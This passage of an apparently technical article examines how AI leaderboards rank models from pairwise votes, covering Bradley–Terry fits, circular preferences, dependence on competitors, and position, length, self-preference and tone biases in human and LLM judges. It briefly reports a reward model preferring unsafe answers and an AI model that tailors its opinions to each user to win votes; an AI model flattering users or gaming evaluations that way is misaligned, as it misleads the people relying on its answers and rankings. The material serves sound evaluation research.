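Now suppose the arena collects 1,000 votes on A against B and 1,000 on B against C, but only 100 on A against C. The fitted scores must reproduce each model's total wins. B has 400 wins over A and 600 over C, 1,000 in all, which is possible only if A sits as far above B as B sits above C. Call that distance x. A has 600 wins over B and 40 over C, so x must satisfy

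640 = 1,000 × P(x) + 100 × P(2x)

where P(x) is the chance of winning with a lead of x. The solution is x = 0.303, which gives 575 + 65 = 640. A therefore scores about +0.30, B scores 0 and C scores −0.30. On the Elo scale A stands 105 points above C and should beat it 65% of the time. In fact, A loses to C 60% of the time.

The circle itself treats all three alike, so the order depends entirely on which pair has few votes:

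| Pair with only 100 votes | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | A (+0.30) | B (0) | C (−0.30) |
| B and C | C (+0.30) | A (0) | B (−0.30) |
| A and B | B (+0.30) | C (0) | A (−0.30) |

A confidence interval does not reveal this problem. With these 2,100 votes, the 95% interval for A's lead over C runs from about 77 to 134 points.

Arena gives more weight to votes on rarely drawn pairs, and that weighting would restore the three-way tie here. If voters had never compared A and C, the weighting couldn't restore the tie, and the fit would put A 141 points above C.

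### A majority favourite in second place

The next example has no circular preferences. Suppose 60% of voters rank three AI models in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Everyone votes consistently, and each pair of models is compared equally often.

| Model | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
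| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A is the Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats each rival head to head. But B has the highest average win rate, because it beats C every time, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first. With B's score set to zero, A's is −0.305 and C's is −1.546. B's lead over A is 53 Elo points, which implies that B beats A 58% of the time, but B wins only 40%. The actual win rates satisfy weak transitivity but not strong transitivity, which would require A to beat C every time because B does.

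This is the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. With 100 voters, B gets 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140 points, A gets 120 and C gets 40. Each point is a win in a pairwise comparison, so ranking by points is the same as ranking by average win rate.

On an even schedule, Bradley–Terry gives the same order as counting the votes each one won. If B's score is higher than A's, the formula gives B a better chance than A against each of the other opponents and a better than even chance against A. B's predicted wins therefore add up to more than A's. Since the fit makes predicted wins equal actual wins, B must have won more votes.

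Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, when the pairs are evenly sampled, a Bradley–Terry fit orders the options by Borda count, averaged over any "hidden context". Hidden context is anything that affects votes but is missing from the data, such as the voter's identity or the standard the voter judged by.

That average does not reflect how much each voter cares. In an example from the same paper, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' votes. Most customers have high incomes and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students. The few customers who need the grant care a great deal, but their votes count no more than anyone else's, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always rank options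 by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many comparisons it has.

They then tested the effect of mixing votes cast by different standards. They trained three reward models, which are programs that learn from human votes to score answers. One learned from votes for the more helpful answer, another from votes for the less harmful answer, and the third from both sets. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into unsafe behaviour, the helpfulness model scored the unsafe answer higher 52.4% of the time, the harmlessness model 3.7% and the combined model 25.1%, so the combined model followed neither standard.

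A ranking can put the wrong answer first even when voters don't disagree about which is best. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that a vote can split almost evenly because the answers are equally good or because the difference is hard to notice. Suppose A is truly best, B second and C worst, but A's advantage takes careful reading while C's faults are obvious. Voters choose A over each rival 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. The majority is right in every pairing, but B ranks first because it wins 64% of its votes on average and A wins 60%. Xing's explanation doesn't fit everything in the Arena votes. Bakshi and colleagues object that it predicts voters will separate hard-to-distinguish answers less sharply, whereas Arena voters separate near-copies more sharply than their scores imply.

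Whether B is the wrong winner in the 60/40 case depends on the reader's purpose. Someone choosing between A and B for a typical user should want A. Someone picking one AI model for everybody might prefer B, which every voter ranks first or second, over A, which 40% of voters rank last. But leaderboards encourage people to compare two models directly, and the Borda order doesn't show which of the two most voters prefer.

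### Dependence on the other competitors

B's lead in this example also depends on C, which has no chance of coming first. Removing C leaves only the 60-to-40 result between A and B, so A leads by 70 Elo points instead of trailing by 53, even though no voter has changed their mind about A or B.

If the Bradley–Terry formula were exactly true, removing a competitor would leave the gaps between the others' scores unchanged, apart from chance variation. Fleisig and colleagues tested this on about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 AI models. They left out one family of models at a time, refitted the scores, and compared the order of the remaining models with their order in the full fit. Including a family could move another model up or down by one to four places. For 42% of models, there was a single competitor whose presence raised their rank by at least one place.

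These figures are the largest effects Fleisig and colleagues could find for each model, and they are partly noise, because removing a family also removes its votes. Removing the same number of random votes reproduced some of the movement, but not all of it. For 38% of models, removing a single competitor had a larger effect than random removal did in five trials. A shift of one or two places matters little in the middle of a ranking, but it could easily decide which model comes first.

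### How common circles are

Xu and colleagues measured circles among language-model judges. They used AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge compares each AI model's answers with those of a single baseline model. Their judges, GPT-4-Turbo and the older GPT-3.5-Turbo, compared three models' answers to each instruction. The judges saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results. This table gives the share of instructions on which the judge's preferences were circular:

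| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between first, second and third | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| First well ahead, the others close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| First and second close, third well behind | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| First and second close, second and third close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

Comparing three answers in pairs has eight possible outcomes, two of which are circular, so a judge who flipped a coin each time would produce circular preferences 25% of the time. GPT-3.5-Turbo did not do much better. The order of the answers changed at least one of its three choices on more than 96% of instructions. But position bias doesn't explain all circular preferences. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes produced them even where its choices were the same in both orders, and asking it to reason step by step reduced its position bias but made circular preferences more common.

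Counting circles gives a near miss the same weight as a complete reversal. Xu and colleagues therefore also predicted each preference from the other two with the Bradley–Terry formula and measured how far off the prediction was. On this second measure, GPT-4-Turbo averaged 0.11 to 0.14 and GPT-3.5-Turbo about 0.26.

Rates in other studies can look very different because researchers count in different ways. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, reports violations of transitivity in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. It excludes trios in which one answer wins both of the first two comparisons, because the third comparison then can't complete a circle.

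Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, report a startling 67.96% for the judge Qwen2.5-Max. They counted the share of answers that belong to any group connected by circles, and one odd result can pull in a whole field. Suppose a judge ranks 14 answers in perfect order, except that the last beats the first. By this measure all 14 answers are circular, or 100%. A count of circular trios, which the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Babington Smith introduced and *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) applies to language models, gives a much calmer picture:

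circular trios = n(n−1)(n−2)/6 − sum over answers of w(w−1)/2

Here n is the number of answers and w is the number of other answers that a given answer beats. The result is 12 circular trios out of 364, or 3.3%.

Yu and colleagues also trained a smaller judge on data from which they had removed the comparisons that caused circles. This judge was more consistent, with their measure falling from 64.28% to 50.50%, but its agreement with human judges rose by only 0.6%.

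Circular preferences on single questions mostly disappear when results are averaged over many questions. Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions for 20 AI models and found no circles among the models, though a few appeared when they showed each pair only once, in a random order. They also found milder departures, which they call "soft" non-transitivity. For example, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o at 50%, GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, and GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time. But these three results satisfy even strong stochastic transitivity, because 72% is higher than 68%. They differ only from the exact Bradley–Terry prediction, by four points.

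Human votes seem to follow a similar pattern. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other model selected for the study in an early set of Arena votes, but the full set of win rates did not fit a single consistent order.

One score per model can reproduce the win rates exactly only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of opponents. In the 60% circle, each step adds 0.405, for a total of 1.216. Xing used this rule to measure how much of the variation in log-odds was cyclic in 15,001 decisive Arena votes on 74 pairs of models. The share was 4.2%, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where the Bradley–Terry formula was true and any cyclic variation came from chance. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The excess was largest for programming questions.

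This is good evidence against the exact formula but weak evidence for truly circular preferences. A loop can fail to add up to zero even if its majorities all fit a single ranking, and voters who separate near-copies more sharply would produce the same sign. Xing also notes that pooling different questions and voters can by itself create cyclic patterns.

Predicting votes is a more practical test. Bakshi and colleagues compared the plain formula, extended to predict ties, with more flexible models, including one that can represent circles. The plain formula had an average loss of about 1.05 on Arena votes kept out of the fit. The flexible models lowered this by at most 0.0002, and they did worse than the formula on pairs of AI models that never appeared together in the votes used for fitting. The formula's failures on Arena are real, but modelling circles does almost nothing to fix them.

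### What the remedies give up

The simplest remedy is a round-robin schedule, in which every pair meets equally often. It prevents the reversal in the uneven circle, where A came first only because it seldom met C. It also avoids the problems of comparing every model with a single baseline. When Xu and colleagues used each of their 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of models kept the same rank throughout. A round robin scored with the Bradley–Terry model agreed better with Chatbot Arena's human ranking than the single-baseline method did, but the difference was small once both methods corrected for answer length (rank correlations of 96.4% and 95.0%).

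A balanced schedule is hard to achieve because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, and an arena can't schedule retired models. Xu and colleagues offer a compromise that places a new model using something like binary search. Adding a model to a board of 20 this way takes about 5 match-ups instead of 19 and gives nearly the same ranking. But even a perfectly balanced schedule wouldn't put A first in the 60/40 case, because it would produce the Borda order.

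Another approach keeps the scores and reports how much they leave out. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), by Jiang, Lim, Yao and Ye, introduced a method now known as HodgeRank. Applied to log-odds, it splits each pair's result into a gap between two scores and a cyclic remainder, choosing the scores that make the remainders as small as possible. On an even schedule, a model's score is the sum of its log-odds against all opponents divided by the number of models. Three small records, all with equal votes per pair, show what this adds:

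| A over B | B over C | A over C | Scores of A, B and C | Cyclic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 0.50, 0, −0.50 | 1.8% |
| 75% | 75% | 60% | 0.50, 0, −0.50 | 41.5% |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | 0, 0, 0 | 100% |

The top two records have the same scores, and the cyclic share shows which record those scores fit. With more competitors, the remainder splits further into loops of three and inconsistencies that appear only around longer loops. But HodgeRank does not correct the ranking. Jiang and colleagues describe its scores as a generalization of the Borda count to incomplete and uneven data, and Xing shows that they nearly match the Bradley–Terry scores when win rates are close to 50%. The cyclic share is best used as a warning that the scores may fit poorly, and it needs a comparison with chance, as in Xing's test, because small samples always produce some loops.

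A multi-dimensional preference model can represent the circle itself. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes one that gives each answer a list of numbers (a vector) instead of a single score. In the simplest version, each competitor has two numbers, x and y, and

log-odds that i beats j = x_i y_j − y_i x_j

Swapping i and j only changes the sign, as it should. If every y equals 1, the formula becomes x_i − x_j, which is Bradley–Terry again. But three arrows of length 0.68, spaced evenly around a clock face, reproduce the 60% circle. Arrows arranged this way have no first place, so the model produces win rates but no leaderboard. It also has more numbers to estimate, and the Arena results suggest the extra numbers aren't worth estimating there.

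Siththaranjan and colleagues keep one dimension but give each answer a range of possible scores. The method can detect that something is missing, but it can't identify who disagrees or why. In one version, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness votes and 77% for the harmlessness votes, but only 53% when the two sets were combined.

Majority-based rules work directly from the head-to-head results. Copeland's rule ranks competitors by how many rivals they beat, so in the 60/40 case A comes first with two wins, ahead of B with one. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes, and it also puts A first. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) find in *Differential Voting* that Copeland and Kemeny always choose a Condorcet winner if there is one, while Bradley–Terry may not.

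Copeland's rule ignores margins, so a 51% win counts as much as a 99% win. This is a serious drawback when the top models are a few Elo points apart, because many wins would be due to chance. The order of two models also depends on which others are included. Suppose A beats B, but B beats C and D, and both beat A. B ranks above A because it has two wins to A's one, but without C and D, A would rank above B. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem cannot be fully solved. With three or more options, no rule for combining voters' rankings can always respect unanimous preferences and keep the order of two options independent of the rest, unless it copies one voter.

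The remaining remedies either abandon a single ranking for everyone or change whom it has to satisfy. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, argue for several rankings, based on about 89,000 decisive Arena votes in 116 languages. They report that 72% of these votes cancel out against opposite votes on the same pair of models. An average split of 64 to 36 is enough to cancel 72% of votes, and closely matched models would produce that split even if all voters had the same tastes, so the figure alone doesn't show that tastes differ.

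In their data, rankings fitted to one language or language family spread the models much further apart than rankings fitted to random groups of votes. The global top five moved by an average of 5 to 14 places across language families. Some of this may reflect ability rather than taste, since an AI model can write well in English and badly in Turkish, but the difference matters to a Turkish speaker either way.

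Moondra and colleagues also found that five rankings together "cover" 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking. A ranking covers a vote if it gave the winner a high enough chance of winning. This comparison is much too favourable to the small rankings. Some of them are based on as few as 50 votes, and the researchers scored each language's ranking on the votes used to fit it. A ranking of 52 models has 51 free parameters, so it can match 50 votes closely whatever the voters think. A vote also counts towards the 96% if any one of the five rankings covers it. Two rankings with widely spread scores, one the reverse of the other, could together cover nearly all votes even if voters chose by coin flip. Separate leaderboards for large languages and common tasks are still sensible, provided each has enough votes of its own.

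Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, keep a single list but ask that it serve every large group. They start with a problem that no analysis of pooled votes can solve. Suppose 60% of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40% rank them in reverse order. Haghtalab and colleagues construct a second population, with ten different rankings, in which every pair of models has the same win rate as in the first. Bradley–Terry ranks a, b and c as the top three in both populations. Those three include every user's favourite in the second population, but in the first they are the three models that 40% of users like least.

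Under their standard, called local stability, a top-k list fails if more than 1/k of users prefer some model outside the list to everything on it. The top three fail in the first population because 40% of users prefer f to all of them, which is above the 33% limit. To see whether this could happen in practice, the researchers simulated users whose tastes clustered around Arena's 20 largest question categories. When users within each cluster were very alike, the Bradley–Terry top four and top five failed. With more varied users only the top five failed, and with very varied users no list did. The researchers' own methods passed every time.

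Those methods need information that Arena's published votes don't contain. Each user has to make several comparisons, with the number growing roughly in proportion to the number of models ranked, and the site has to choose each pair based on that user's earlier answers. The methods would also move a model that a large minority loves above models that beat it head to head, so a higher rank would no longer mean that most people prefer that model to the one just below it.

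## How judges bias comparisons

Voters can disagree because they want different things, but they also make mistakes. Some mistakes are random, such as a misclick, a distracted reading, or a close call that would go the other way on another day. Random error widens confidence intervals and pulls win rates towards 50% (if a fifth of voters choose by coin flip, a 70% win rate becomes 66%). This narrows the gaps between AI models but doesn't change their order, provided voters are equally careless about every pair. Bias is a consistent pull towards answers with a particular feature. If one model's answers have that feature more often than another's, bias shifts their scores, and collecting more votes doesn't reduce the error.

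Suppose two AI models are equally good, but one always writes the longer answer, and the judge adds 0.2 to the log-odds of whichever answer is longer. The wordier model wins 55% of the votes, which puts it 35 Elo points ahead at any sample size:

| Votes | True lead | Expected lead | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 35 | −34 to 103 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 35 | 13 to 56 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 35 | 28 to 42 |
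| 100,000 | 0 | 35 | 33 to 37 |

The interval still contains the true lead of zero after 100 votes but not after 1,000, and more votes make the wrong answer look more certain. The size of the error depends on how consistently one model writes the longer answer. If the wordier model does so only 80% of the time, its false lead falls to 21 points. If each model writes the longer answer half the time, the judge's preference for length favors neither model and only adds noise.

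In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated five biased judges comparing eight AI models. Fitting scores without allowing for the judges' biases produced 95% intervals that contained the true win probability 55% of the time with 1,000 votes and only 36% of the time with 10,000.

A bias of 0.2 is realistic. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) estimated that one standard deviation of extra length added 0.163 to an answer's log-odds of winning (95% interval 0.058 to 0.268), or 28 Elo points. They used GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of 80 chat questions.

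### Position

Researchers measure position bias by showing a judge the same two answers in both orders. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge names a different winner after the swap. Some flips are due to indecision, so researchers also measure how far the share of wins for whichever answer is shown first, over both orders, is from 50%. Zheng and colleagues, from the team that launched Chatbot Arena, described this bias in machine judges in 2023, along with biases towards longer answers and towards the judge's own answers.

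Position bias has nearly vanished from the best current judges. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, counted the verdicts that changed when they swapped the order of the options, and subtracted the number that changed when they resent the same prompt. The difference was 37 verdicts per 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, both older judges, but at most 6 for five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Cheaper judges still have the problem, with the difference reaching 24 among eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of text.

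In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in spring 2026, with the newer models' built-in reasoning switched off. The share of comparisons won by the first answer differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B.

The effect of order depends on the task as well as the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 departed from 50% by only 4.1 points in that test, which used chat answers. On news summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs on which the same model's verdicts depended on the order. The model chose the second summary in both orders for 794 of these pairs and the first in both orders for one.

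In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) also had four LLM judges choose between news summaries, trimmed to nearly equal length. Swapping the order of the summaries changed the judges' picks 24% to 53% of the time, and the judges usually favoured the summary next to the article in the prompt. The researchers suggest that position decides the winner when nothing else separates two answers. That is plausible, although the pairs whose winner changed were hardly more alike than the rest. When judges could declare a tie and assessed each criterion separately, disagreement between the two orders fell by 44% to 65%.

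A very high flip rate proves position bias. If a judge ignores position and picks the answer it prefers with probability p each time, it flips, or changes its choice when the order is swapped, with probability 2p(1 − p), which can't exceed 50%. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used this limit in *Who Judges Matters* to test four families of open models from 2024. Gemma 2 flipped on 78.8% of pairs, so indecision can't fully explain its flips. A judge that ignored content and picked the first answer 88% of the time would flip about that often (0.88² + 0.12² = 0.79).

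### Length, formatting and emotional tone

When Zarei and colleagues let the AI models write summaries without strict limits, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. When they held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the slightly longer one won 57%. GPT-OSS-120b came within 10% of the requested length on 60% of its first drafts, while GLM-4.5-Air did so on 7%.

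Newer AI judges also tend to rank longer answers higher. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote each one. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places higher, after controlling for the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer.

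Two other results seem to point the opposite way. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges (below 0.011). In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded answers padded with filler, but all five judges from 2026 penalized them, often rejecting the better answer once it was padded. Current judges may well reward length that adds content and penalize length that doesn't, and the two effects together could produce a correlation near zero.

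For human voters, formatting can matter more than length. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,571 votes by 357 medical professionals on answers to their own questions. Bold text and lists had a statistically significant effect on the votes, while headings and citations did not. Preferred answers were longer (a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804), but length had no clear effect after controlling for formatting and for the model that wrote the answer. Adjusting for style moved Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking from first place to third and Gemini 2.5 Pro from second to first. Overall, the scores changed little (the correlation between scores before and after adjustment was 0.96), and the top three models were probably too close to separate with so few votes.

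Emotional wording has a large effect on judges. When Lukassen and colleagues gave the better answer a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%. Language models from 2026 were at least as sensitive to tone as those from 2024. But GPT-4-Turbo wrote the emotional versions, and it may also have made them less clear.

### A judge's own answers and its relatives'

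A machine judge that prefers its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. Comparing how much a judge supports its own family's answers with how much other judges support those same answers helps separate the two. By this measure, Awuni and colleagues found the same bias in Qwen and Yi, 7.6 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma. A simpler measure, how much more a judge supports its own family than other families, made Qwen look strongly biased (16.0 points) and Yi not at all (−0.4), because Qwen wrote the best answers in the study and Yi the worst.

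The average was 6.7 percentage points, which equals about 47 Elo points near an even split if every vote comes from a judge related to one of the two models. It was also larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in AlpacaEval's top ten.

Ansari and colleagues applied the same idea to rankings. On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The bias was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 places, and smallest for Qwen 3.8 27B, at 0.32. For Claude Opus 5 it was 0.97, but the other judges already ranked its answers second on average, so it could place them only about one place higher. The judges didn't know who wrote each answer, so hiding names offers little protection against this bias. It fell by about 8% when the researchers revealed the names. Their check against doctors' opinions is incomplete, so the results don't show whether a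 judge's ranking was better or worse than the other judges' rankings.

The most likely reason judges favor related models is familiarity. For the judges that Awuni and colleagues tested, each word or word fragment in a related model's answer was about twice as predictable as in an unrelated model's. Controlling for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%, although this doesn't prove that predictability causes it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score selections rather than free text, which removes most of a model's recognizable style. The judges' preference for their own work disappeared, but it returned when the researchers labelled a selection as the judge's own, even if the label was false.

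Some studies find no self-preference. Zarei and colleagues saw none overall in the one model that both wrote and judged summaries, and *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found none for three models' answers after subtracting human scores. Some apparent self-preference is poor judgment, because a model that gets a question wrong will often miss the same mistake when judging. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore counts only how much more a judge favours its own wrong answer than an equally weak rival's.

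### Agreement and confidence

People tend to prefer answers that agree with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated answers that affirmed their view 9% higher in quality than answers that didn't. The study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) is closer to an arena vote. After short chats with an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging assistant, 500 people chose one to continue with, and 54.6% picked the agreeable one. Those who picked it often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites earlier evidence that human votes can favour agreeable answers even when they are no more truthful.

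Machine judges can also defer to an opinion they have already seen. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that could check whether a program had moved a database correctly. It confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but after seeing a false verdict from an earlier "expert", it lowered its score from 0.99 to 0.70 and failed the program. A claimed majority sways machine judges less. Lukassen and colleagues told judges that 60% to 90% of people preferred the worse answer, which biased five of the eight typed decision models but none of the 2026 language models. A machine judge's own prior opinions also matter, especially in debates on subjective questions, according to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025).

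The evidence on confident tone is thinner. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) gave language models hedged and confident versions of job-interview answers with the same technical content. Llama 70B praised 5 of 11 confident answers for exceptional competence or deep understanding, but credited no hedged answer with clear understanding. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that reward models score plain statements above emphatic ones and give hedged statements negative scores. The people whose votes trained those reward models probably disliked hedging too.

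*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people rely too much on confidently worded answers in several languages. It also found that an AI model's tone depends on the language. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions of certainty or doubt weakened the claim, while in Mandarin 80% strengthened it. A preference for confident answers could therefore affect the same model's ranking differently on leaderboards for different languages. None of these studies measured votes between rival AI models, so the size of the effect on a leaderboard is unknown.

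### What swapping and random assignment remove

Position bias cancels if each AI model appears first in half of its comparisons. Otherwise it helps some models and hurts others. In the MT-Bench data, Katoch and colleagues found that Claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, while LLaMA-13B mostly appeared first. When Liu and colleagues fitted a ranking to 20 machine judges' verdicts on MT-Bench, Claude-v1 ranked highest. After they adjusted for position, GPT-4 ranked highest, as it did in human votes.

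Judging every pair in both orders and averaging the results still compresses the scores if the judge favors one position. Let D be the share of equally matched pairs on which a judge picks the first answer, minus the share on which it picks the second. Liu and colleagues show that, for close contests, this averaging multiplies the gap in log-odds by about 1 − D². A judge that picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, so the factor is 0.36. A true lead of 35 Elo points would appear as about 13.

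Random assignment of voters also evens out some differences of opinion. If voters are divided on an issue, an AI model that always takes one side gains some votes and loses others. But a model that adapts its opinion to each user can gain votes from nearly all of them, however the site assigns voters.

Swapping the order of two answers doesn't cancel judges' biases about length, formatting and tone, because these features are part of how a model writes and move with the text. It doesn't cancel a judge's preference for related models either. A panel of judges from several model families reduces that preference, but a model with no relatives on the panel is still at a disadvantage. Removing these biases requires either changing the answers, such as by fixing their length, or using a statistical model to estimate each effect and subtract it.

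### Human and machine judges

The 21 machine judges in Norman and colleagues' study matched the human verdict on 79% to 85% of MT-Bench pairs, excluding pairs that people called a tie. The researchers emphasize Cohen's κ, which ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Correcting for chance can't explain such a large drop, since 85% agreement would give a κ of 0.78 if two judges matched a third of the time by luck. Most of the drop probably comes from ties, which apparently count in κ but not in the percentages.

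People also disagree with each other. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, two trained annotators gave the same verdict on 66.5% of 400 pairs, with ties allowed. On the pairs where they agreed, the panel of older open models matched them 57% of the time, while always giving the most common verdict would have matched them 42% of the time.

A judge model can match human preferences well but be poor at spotting the correct answer. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest agreement with human preferences (κ) on MT-Bench but came twentieth of 21 on JudgeBench, which uses questions with objectively correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on both.

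Experts can disagree with a crowd because they notice different things. In *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example with a coding expert and two generalists. Answer A is correct but terse, while B is polished but contains a fatal bug. The expert prefers A 62% of the time, and each generalist only 15% of the time. If their votes are weighted equally, A wins 31% of the time, so B ranks first, and more votes from the same three judges only make that order more certain. But experts care about more than correctness. Of the 153 MedArena votes with a stated reason, about a third cited depth and detail, and about a fifth cited accuracy.

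Human and machine judges can disagree about single answers and still rank models in the same order, because independent errors average out over many questions. After Liu and colleagues corrected for position bias, the machine judges ranked six models on MT-Bench in the same order as 1,689 human votes did. But ranking six models is an easy test. The gaps between models at the top of a large leaderboard are small, so a bias that people and machines don't share could more easily make their rankings differ.

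Biases that judges share are harder to detect because they don't produce disagreement. Two judges who always choose the longer answer will agree every time, whatever the answers contain. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 wrong verdicts by the decision model Jev on HealthBench, a medical test. Three language models repeated those wrong verdicts 55.8% of the time, against a baseline of 27.5%. Lukassen and colleagues likewise found that decision models and language models changed their verdicts on largely the same prompts.

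A jury of models gains little accuracy when its judges make the same mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time, but if they all make the same mistakes, it stays at 80%. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that majority voting did not improve its machine judges' accuracy, and attributes this to correlated errors. A judge's consistency also doesn't show that it is right. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B repeated its own verdicts almost perfectly but had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges.

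### When style is part of quality

A preference for style may not be a bias. Someone who asks for help with a contract may need headings to find the relevant clause, and a longer medical answer may contain a warning that a shorter one leaves out. Clinicians on MedArena often gave clear presentation as a reason for their vote. If a ranking is supposed to show which AI model people would rather use, subtracting the effect of formatting removes part of what the ranking should measure.

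Researchers can test whether a feature affects votes by changing only that feature. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) randomly assigned hedged, neutral or confident wording to explanations with and without errors. Such experiments can separate the effect of tone from that of content, but they can't settle whether tone should count, which depends on what the ranking is meant to measure. Changing people's minds with a confident tone is part of the skill in a ranking of persuasiveness, but the tone's effect on votes is an error in a ranking of accuracy whenever the confidence is unjustified.

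Lukassen and colleagues' study raises the same difficulty. They told judges to ignore length, so they counted marking down a padded answer as bias, although many readers would call it good judgment. They also counted it as bias when an added citation turned a judge against an answer. But the citations were fake, and some were implausible, so the judges may have been right to distrust them.

Favoring an answer for its position is easier to call a bias, because an answer doesn't improve by appearing second. A judge's added preference for a related model's writing is also hard to defend, unless human readers share it. Favoring answers that agree with the user is more contentious. Some people want a supportive assistant, and a ranking of what users enjoy should reflect that. But the people who chose the agreeable assistant were no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice, so their choices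 would be a poor guide for someone looking for advice.

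## Statistical corrections for biased judges

One way to correct a ranking for bias is to add the bias to the Bradley–Terry model as a separate term. The fit then attributes part of each vote to the bias and the rest to the difference in scores. If judge r sees A's answer first and B's second, the extended model is

log-odds that A wins = (s_A − s_B) + p_r + (a_rA − a_rB) + b × (L_A − L_B)

The first bracket is the ordinary gap in scores. The position term, p_r, is positive if the judge favours whichever answer comes first. The affinity, a_rA, is the extra credit that judge r gives to A's answers. Researchers usually fit a single affinity for all AI models from the judge's own family. L is the length of an answer, and b is how much each extra unit of length adds to the log-odds. Other features of style, such as bold text, each get a coefficient. A judge's general strictness needs no term,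 because it affects both answers equally and cancels out. The model is still a logistic regression.

Katoch and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to verdicts on MT-Bench. They estimated a bonus of 0.163 for each standard deviation of extra length, 0.165 for appearing second and 0.411 for coming from the judge's own family. Suppose two AI models are equally good, but one is from the judge's family, appears second and writes an answer one standard deviation longer. Its bonuses add up to 0.739, so it wins 68% of the time, as if it led by 128 Elo points. Correcting for these biases reversed the order of roughly one pair of models in ten.

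The family estimate is the least reliable of the three. The researchers give no confidence interval for it, and their chart shows models from the judge's family moving up after the correction, although removing a bonus should by itself move them down.

### Arena's style control

Arena's style control uses the same model but keeps only the scores and the style terms. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced it, partly to explain why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. The first version added four features, which changed the ranking. Arena lists them as answer length in tokens (words or word fragments) and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists.

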